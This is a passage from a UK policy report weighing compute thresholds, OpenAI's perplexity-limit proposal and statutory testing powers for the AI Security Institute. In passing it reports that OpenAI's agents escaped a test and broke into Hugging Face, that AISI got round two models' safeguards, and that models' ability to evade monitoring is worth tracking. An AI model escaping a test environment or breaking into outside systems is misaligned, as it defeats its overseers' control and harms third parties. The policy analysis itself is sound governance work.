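| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Unpublished; assumed above 10^26 | Yes | Yes (154) | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 (2025) | Unpublished; assumed above 10^26 | Yes | No (137) | Yes |
| OpenAI, o3 (2025) | Unpublished; estimated below 10^26 | No | Yes (149) | Yes |
| Anthropic, most 2026 Claude models | Below 10^26, according to Anthropic | No | Yes (inferred) | Yes |
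| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25, estimated from published figures | No | No (inferred) | Yes |
| DeepSeek, R1 (May 2025 version) | About 3.3 × 10^24, estimated from published figures | No | Probably | Unknown |
| Stability AI, Stable LM 2 12B (2024) | About 1.4 × 10^23, estimated from published figures | No | No (inferred) | No |

The estimate for o3 is based on its pre-training loss, which is almost the same as that of GPT-4o, a model released before any in Epoch's records had passed 10^26. OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning it added. DeepSeek's figure is for the pre-training of V3, the model underneath R1, and uses the 37 billion parameters that are active for each token. Using all 671 billion in the formula would give 6 × 10^25, about 18 times too much. The word "probably" reflects DeepSeek's description of the May 2025 version of R1 as approaching o3. Stability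 AI is a small London company, best known for its image generator. The scores for Gemini come from Epoch and those for OpenAI's models come from Anthropic's version of the index, so small differences between them mean little.

If a score of 140 marked a model of concern, the compute threshold would catch one of the four, Gemini 3 Pro. It would wrongly include GPT-4.5 and miss o3, most of the 2026 Claude models and R1. OpenAI's two models are the clearest example of the problem, because the threshold would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the stronger o3.

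The company test does much better. It covers Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrongly includes only Meta, which it does only because the table uses a 2024 model. Whether it would cover DeepSeek depends on accounts that a UK regulator could not easily check. All three tests exclude Stability AI, which seems right for this model.

A threshold of 10^25 would fix most of the problem. It would probably cover o3 and most of the Claude models, though it would also include Llama 3.1. It would still miss R1, which was trained with a third of that compute.

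Seven hand-picked models are not enough to estimate error rates. The results also depend on the pass mark. At 135, GPT-4.5 would no longer be a false inclusion, and at 145, R1 might no longer be an omission. The index measures general ability, so a high score doesn't mean that a model can help anyone build a weapon. But o3 and the Claude models would still be omissions at a pass mark of 135, because their training compute is below California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Those omissions are the strongest evidence against using that threshold in the UK.

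### OpenAI's alternative: perplexity

If compute is becoming a poorer indicator of a model's ability, legislators could try to measure something closer to ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the article the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

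Perplexity is another way to express pre-training loss. If a model's average loss is L, using natural logarithms, its perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 corresponds to a perplexity of roughly 2.5. OpenAI measured loss on computer code that the models had not seen in training.

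Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which ones. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

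Perplexity is an attractive measure for anyone worried about algorithmic efficiency, because it does not change when a developer finds a way to train the same model with half the compute. Under a compute threshold, that developer would look safer. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Speaking in a personal capacity, the employee called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute", because efficiency gains seem to be such a large part of the acceleration in AI research.

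Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's loss, about 0.876, was lower than o3's, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable. Loss is also easy to game. 凤凰网科技's Chinese news article *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pre-training would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models behaving in ways their developers didn't intend. Anthropic uses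 thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a perplexity limit could be gamed. A model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to some tokens that do occur, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. They still support a perplexity limit as one part of a larger scheme, because they think any slowdown would help.

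Researchers can partly measure how much a limit would leave out. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. Ivanov doubts that closed models can be assumed to behave the same way, but if they did, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

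### Do the objections apply to compute?

Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning applies fully to a compute threshold that counts only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended, and less to one that counts all training. Perplexity cannot be adjusted in the same way, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Compute is harder to game than perplexity. A developer can worsen its perplexity score without weakening its model, but it can't do the same training with fewer operations. It could still lower its reported figure by leaving out some operations or by distilling a larger model, but a regulator could look for both. Compute is also easier to compare across laboratories, because each laboratory measures loss on its own data and divides text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which by itself lowers Anthropic's perplexity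 per token.

The objection about incentives is harder to answer, because a compute threshold encourages developers to use methods it doesn't count. A threshold that covers only pre-training encourages reinforcement learning, as a perplexity limit would, while one that covers all training encourages distillation and heavier use of inference. The incentive should be weak as long as crossing the threshold leads only to notification and testing. Pachocki's limit would require a developer to stop, so it would give companies a much stronger reason to find a way round it.

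Kaplan would track loss, the finished model's ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. None of these is available before training, so none could replace compute in a duty to notify. Perplexity could still help a British regulator after notification. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for measuring every company's models. A developer that had notified the regulator of a large run could report its results on those texts at each checkpoint, and an unexpectedly low loss would be a reason to run the more expensive tests sooner.

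## Whether the AI Security Institute needs statutory powers

A compute figure or an unexpectedly low loss can help a regulator decide which models to examine, but testing those models requires access to them. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) would almost certainly do the testing. At present, it gets access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and if its tests reveal problems, it can only give advice.

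### What AISI can and cannot do

AISI tests advanced models before and after release. In an April 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that its role was to gather evidence about risks, assess developers' safeguards and suggest improvements. He said it had tested over 30 models, the same total he had given the previous October, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), so the official count is a poor measure of how fast the institute works. Constantin reported in December that two OpenAI tools had broken AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours.

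The government set up the institute inside its technology department, without an Act of Parliament. Ministers can therefore rename, redirect or close it without a parliamentary vote, and it has no legal right to access AI developers' models or information.

In January 2026 Narayan answered a question about what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model if AISI found a serious risk that it would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In his reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he cited the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and the laws on dangerous chemical and biological incidents. A department could use the Act to refuse to buy the model, and the incident laws might help after somebody had tried to use it. He named no power to stop a company releasing the model to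 the public.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since given ministers one new power, to make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, House of Commons Library briefing). They had not used it by mid-October.

AISI changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and narrowed its focus. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyber attacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In a debate that December, an MP called on the government to give safety and security equal importance (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety Debate*, 2025). The narrower focus probably makes a law easier to write, because Parliament can give an inspector powers over weapons and hacking risks without deciding what counts as a biased answer.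 But a model can also do harm that security tests don't cover.

### What ministers promised in 2024

In November 2024 Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the AI bill would make the voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund but don't run from day to day. He wanted the institute to be independent enough to act fully in the interests of British citizens. The government has not made the agreements binding or turned the institute into an arm's-length body.

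The first promise was ambiguous because developers had made two sets of voluntary agreements. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies agreed that governments could test their models before release. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed in Seoul six months later, mostly cover what each developer does itself. They mention outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and the governments they refer to are the companies' home governments, which for most frontier developers means the US government.

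ControlAI understood Kyle to have promised to make the companies' commitments on severe risks mandatory. A law that did only this would require developers to write and follow safety policies, but it might not give AISI a right of access to any models. A bill would need a separate clause on access to fulfil Kyle's full promise.

### The record of voluntary access

There were early signs that the Bletchley agreement was not working. In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to get access to unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and publish the developer's reasons.

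Access then improved. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests they had run on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Anthropic also let AISI test Mythos and Fable before their launch in 2026. Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, AISI can test the model without permission, but the developer can no longer withdraw it.

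Some disputes have been about disclosure. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its main safety information weeks later. The company replied that it was keeping its commitments, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. Both positions were defensible, because the companies promised openness at Seoul without agreeing to a deadline. They also don't have to disclose when AISI received a model, so outsiders can't easily tell whether AISI tested it before or after release. A short legal provision could address both gaps.

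Other complaints concern what happens after a test. According to Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons in May 2026 that AISI's pre-release work had not prevented xAI's chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. It is unclear from her remark whether AISI had tested that version of Grok or looked for this problem.

The clearest case came the next month. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a Lords exchange in which a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Mythos and Fable before their launch, including some that might let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. Anthropic released the models anyway, according to the peer, who asked for AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models, and she did not dispute the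 rest. She said the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves.

Voluntary access worked here, because AISI got the models early enough to find flaws and warn people about them. But Anthropic alone decided whether to launch the two models, and only the American government later acted against them.

The White House then interrupted AISI's access as well with a restriction in September, which it reversed in October. Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that ministers had worked with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from a gathering of AI developers the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly in New York. By then, AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4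 Argon.

"Retain" overstates the continuity of access that had just been restricted and restored. The statement also contains no commitment from the companies or the US government about the next models. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had warned in a 7 July report on science diplomacy that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for such technology, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*.

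### The business committee's case for powers

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praises AISI's work as "invaluable" and wants to protect the cooperation behind it. But the committee points out that a developer that cooperates today could still withhold a new model until after its launch, or keep quiet about an incident. Nor does cooperation ensure that anyone will act when a public body and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

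The record supports some of the committee's points better than others. Its case on access rests mainly on what might happen, since the largest American developers have mostly cooperated since late 2024 and the most serious recent interruption came from the US government. The evidence on incidents is stronger. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face in July, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had to ask Narayan what reporting requirements existed. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The third point is the strongest, because under the present arrangement only the developer's own judgement settles a disagreement like the one over Mythos and Fable.

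The business committee lists several distinct powers that are missing. A power of access would let a public body examine a model. A duty to provide safety evidence before release would require the developer to show why the model was safe enough. A power to restrict or halt deployment would let the state overrule the developer's decision. The committee also wants controls on training and on models that companies use internally before release, and stronger safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed. A law that applied only on the day of release would take effect too late for most of these measures.

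The committee's summary does not assign the powers to a particular body. It also contains no compute threshold or other scope test, and none of its ten gaps concerns which developers a law should cover. The first gap, the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds, suggests that the committee thinks more about danger than size. The committee had come closer to the question of scope in September, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). It proposed to ask whether companies should decide for themselves if their models are powerful enough to need independent testing. If they should not, Parliament needs a test that somebody else can apply.

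Ministers have not entirely ruled out giving the institute statutory powers. Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds has since argued against compulsory testing.

### Should AISI become the regulator?

Even people who want a law disagree about whether AISI should enforce it. ControlAI proposes making the institute an independent regulator under the technology department, with authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. This would be the quickest way to give legal powers to a body that already has the expertise.

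The most detailed argument against statutory powers for AISI is in the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with researchers from Oxford and Cambridge. It recommends giving AISI a legal basis and independence from ministers but no regulatory powers. The institute would develop tests and standards, support outside assessments of developers, and publicly report whether developers complied, while other bodies would punish those that didn't. The paper argues that developers cooperate with AISI because they trust it as a technical body, and that enforcement by AISI would undermine this trust.

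The paper offers two models. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology has influence through its expertise and does not regulate. In British health care, the National Data Guardian issues guidance on the use of patients' data, while the Information Commissioner's Office has the power to enforce data protection law. The paper also warns that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government body, was less effective because it never became independent as planned. More than two years after the paper came out, AISI is in the same position.

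Existing regulators would be the first choice for enforcement, and a new frontier AI regulator might follow. Until then, the technology secretary or another cabinet minister could impose penalties "based on evidence provided by AISI". The scheme's weak point is that developers would have much the same reason to be guarded with AISI as if it imposed the fines itself, since they would know that a bad test result may go straight to a minister who can fine them. Separating AISI from the enforcer helps only if there are rules about what information they can share.

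The paper proposes starting with well-resourced developers of highly capable systems and exempting developers with few resources. It describes writing a threshold into an Act as premature, and says regulators would probably need a changing combination of measures such as compute and training cost. Employees of Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the paper, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it. Their companies would benefit from a weaker AISI, but that doesn't make the argument about trust wrong.

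Later proposals call for stronger powers but don't depend on changing AISI. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the institute's complaint that AISI has world-class technical staff but no connection to regulatory action. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation. Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026) reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" for the whole AI supply chain. Such a body would cover recruitment software and face recognition as well as frontier models, so a compute threshold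 could at most determine which of its duties applied to whom.

Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, takes the opposite view. In June he told the Lords that he opposed a single AI regulator and preferred existing regulators to follow common principles, but he praised AISI's testing (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He cited Matt Clifford, an adviser to successive prime ministers, and described him as apolitical. By September Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic, and Onwurah had written to ask how he could also remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Her letter was not about AISI, but British AI policy draws on a small group of people. Because AISI depends on developers' goodwill and its staff may later work for them, it needs protection from the companies as much as from ministers.

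AISI also needs to answer to Parliament. On 7 September, Byrne's committee complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that the date AISI finally offered was in a parliamentary recess (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). This is a minor grievance while AISI is an advisory body, but it would be serious if AISI could delay a product launch. An Act could address it by requiring AISI to give MPs regular reports and evidence.

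### Would developers share less with an enforcer?

As some officials fear, AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator made developers more guarded or led Washington to object again.

The fear about developers is reasonable because a company can give AISI more or less access. It can let AISI send questions to a model over the internet, which is enough for many tests. It can also provide a version without safeguards, records of the model's reasoning, details of how the safeguards work and an engineer to answer questions. A law can fairly easily require the first kind of access, but requiring a company to be helpful is much harder, and a company that expected a fine might send everything through its lawyers.

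Aviation provides good evidence for separating information-gathering from enforcement. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration, which can take away a pilot's licence, set up a scheme for pilots to report their own near misses. It soon concluded that pilots would trust the scheme more if someone else ran it, and in 1976 NASA took over. NASA removes the names before passing on what it learns, and the scheme has since collected more than a million reports.

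Vaccine regulation, however, is evidence that testing and enforcement can work together when the law requires samples and there is an agreed standard for judging them. The laboratory that independently tests vaccine batches in Britain has been part of the medicines regulator, the MHRA, since 2013. Manufacturers still send it samples because they can't sell a batch without a certificate. AI has no agreed standard yet, so AISI's testers need more help from developers than a vaccine laboratory needs from manufacturers.

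The two cases differ in whether the regulator could find out without being told. If a pilot keeps quiet about a near miss, it may never come to light, whereas a vaccine or an AI model must be released before it can earn money. This suggests giving AISI compulsory access to models that developers intend to sell, and setting up a confidential channel for reporting near misses inside the laboratory to AISI, with limits on using those reports as evidence for fines.

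The European Union has the closest equivalent for AI. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to show whether developers become less open with a body that can both test their models and fine them. The comparison is also inexact, because the Commission, unlike AISI, does not routinely test models before release.

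Developers' present incentives to cooperate could also weaken. They get free work from some of the world's best testers, which they would still want under a law. Since 2024 they have also had a political reason to cooperate, because good voluntary access is the best argument against compulsion. They would lose that reason if ministers ruled out compulsion for good.

A statute would protect AISI's access to models much better against a reluctant company than against the US government. Suppose a British Act forbade the sale of a frontier model until AISI had tested it, and the White House again told developers to keep their models from the institute. An American developer would obey its own government, and British customers would have to wait. The Act could avoid this by suspending the duty when a foreign government prohibits access, or by accepting American test results. The Tony Blair Institute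 paper made a similar proposal, that Britain not repeat safety tests from other countries that had signed the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. But AISI would then lose its independent view of some models just when access was most contested.

### When AISI could demand the Leeds model

A power of access is useful only if it starts early enough, which depends on the scope test. Suppose the company in Leeds starts its training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on 5 January and finishes 100 days later, on 15 April. It spends the summer on reinforcement learning and releases the model on 1 October.

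Under a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the company knows from its training plans that the law will apply. If the Act required notice 30 days before training, AISI would learn of the run on 6 December. It would have no model to test yet, but it could book staff, agree on secure access and ask for checkpoints. The first checkpoint, at a quarter of the planned compute, would be ready on 30 January, and the one at half on 24 February.

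If the duties began only when the run had passed 10^26 FLOP, AISI would have to wait until about 29 March, when the main run would be five-sixths complete. The Act should therefore refer to the compute a developer plans to use as well as the compute it has used.

A capability trigger would be circular, because AISI could demand the model only after a test had shown a dangerous ability, but couldn't run that test without the model. The first result would have to come from the company. If the company ran a thorough hacking test on 1 July and the model showed the dangerous ability, AISI would have three months before release, but it would have only about two weeks if the company waited until the middle of September. A company that did no serious testing would never trigger the power, so it would in effect decide for itself whether its model needed independent tests.

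Designation works better for established developers than for newcomers. AISI could ask a designated company about its plans before December, test models that the company used only internally and come back after every major upgrade. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be obvious candidates, but the Leeds company is new. Even if the regulator opened an investigation on the day it received notice of the run, the investigation could take nine months, the normal limit for the Competition and Markets Authority. The regulator might then not designate the company until 6 September, which would leave 25 days for testing. Without a duty to notify, it might not have heard of the company at all.

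| Trigger | When AISI could first demand access | What it could examine then | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute planned above 10^26 FLOP | 6 December | Training plans, then checkpoints from 30 January | Developers of capable models that need less compute |
| Compute used above 10^26 FLOP | 29 March | A model about five-sixths of the way through its main run | The same developers |
| Dangerous result in the company's own test | 1 July, or later if it delays | A model in its later training | Companies that test badly or not at all |
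| Designation already in force | Any time | Plans, internal models and upgrades | Newcomers |
| Designation nine months after notice | 6 September | A nearly finished model | Newcomers that move faster |

Early access also has limits, because a reassuring test result in February would be weak evidence about a model released in October after a summer of reinforcement learning. AISI would also need the right to test the final version. If the company had to provide it by 1 September, AISI would have a month to test it, and its earlier work on checkpoints would help it use that time well.

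A compute threshold could also give AISI a legal right to fewer models than companies now share with it voluntarily. At 10^26 FLOP, AISI would have no legal right to access most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models. A company that now shares such models might start doing only what the law requires. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover more of these models, and also designating the largest developers would cover the rest, regardless of the compute used.

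AISI could not test every model that a lower threshold would cover. It tested 30 models in its first two years, and at that pace it would need about 11 years to test the 165 models that Kumar and Manning expect to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The law should give it the right to test any of these models without obliging it to test any particular one. In its paper, the Blair Institute likewise proposes that developers remain responsible for safety and pay private assessors to do most of the routine work using AISI's methods.

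### Who could stop a release

The power to halt a model's release needs a stricter trigger than the power to test it, just as licensing needs a more accurate threshold than reporting. Crossing a compute threshold is enough to justify testing a model but not halting its release, which should require evidence that the particular model is dangerous and that its safeguards don't work.

There is also a good case for giving the decision to someone other than AISI. Its scientists could report how long they took to get round a model's safeguards and how much help the model then gave. Whether that risk is acceptable is a political and legal judgement, which the business committee wants to leave with a government that answers to Parliament. A regulator or minister would have to give reasons, and the company would need a quick appeal. The Act should also set a deadline for the tests, because an understaffed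 institute could otherwise delay a launch for months without anyone having decided to block it.

A British order would be most effective against a company like the one in Leeds. Against an American model, it could only prevent sales in Britain, and the Blair Institute warns in its paper that measures that only slow deployment in the UK do little for safety. Even a well-founded order against an open-weight model would be useless if it came a day after release, because copies would already be on computers all over the world.

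Access to a model is valuable even when Britain can't stop its release, as it was with Mythos. If Parliament has to choose, the right to test models is more urgent than the right to block them. It would also place fewer demands on the American companies that ministers are afraid of losing.
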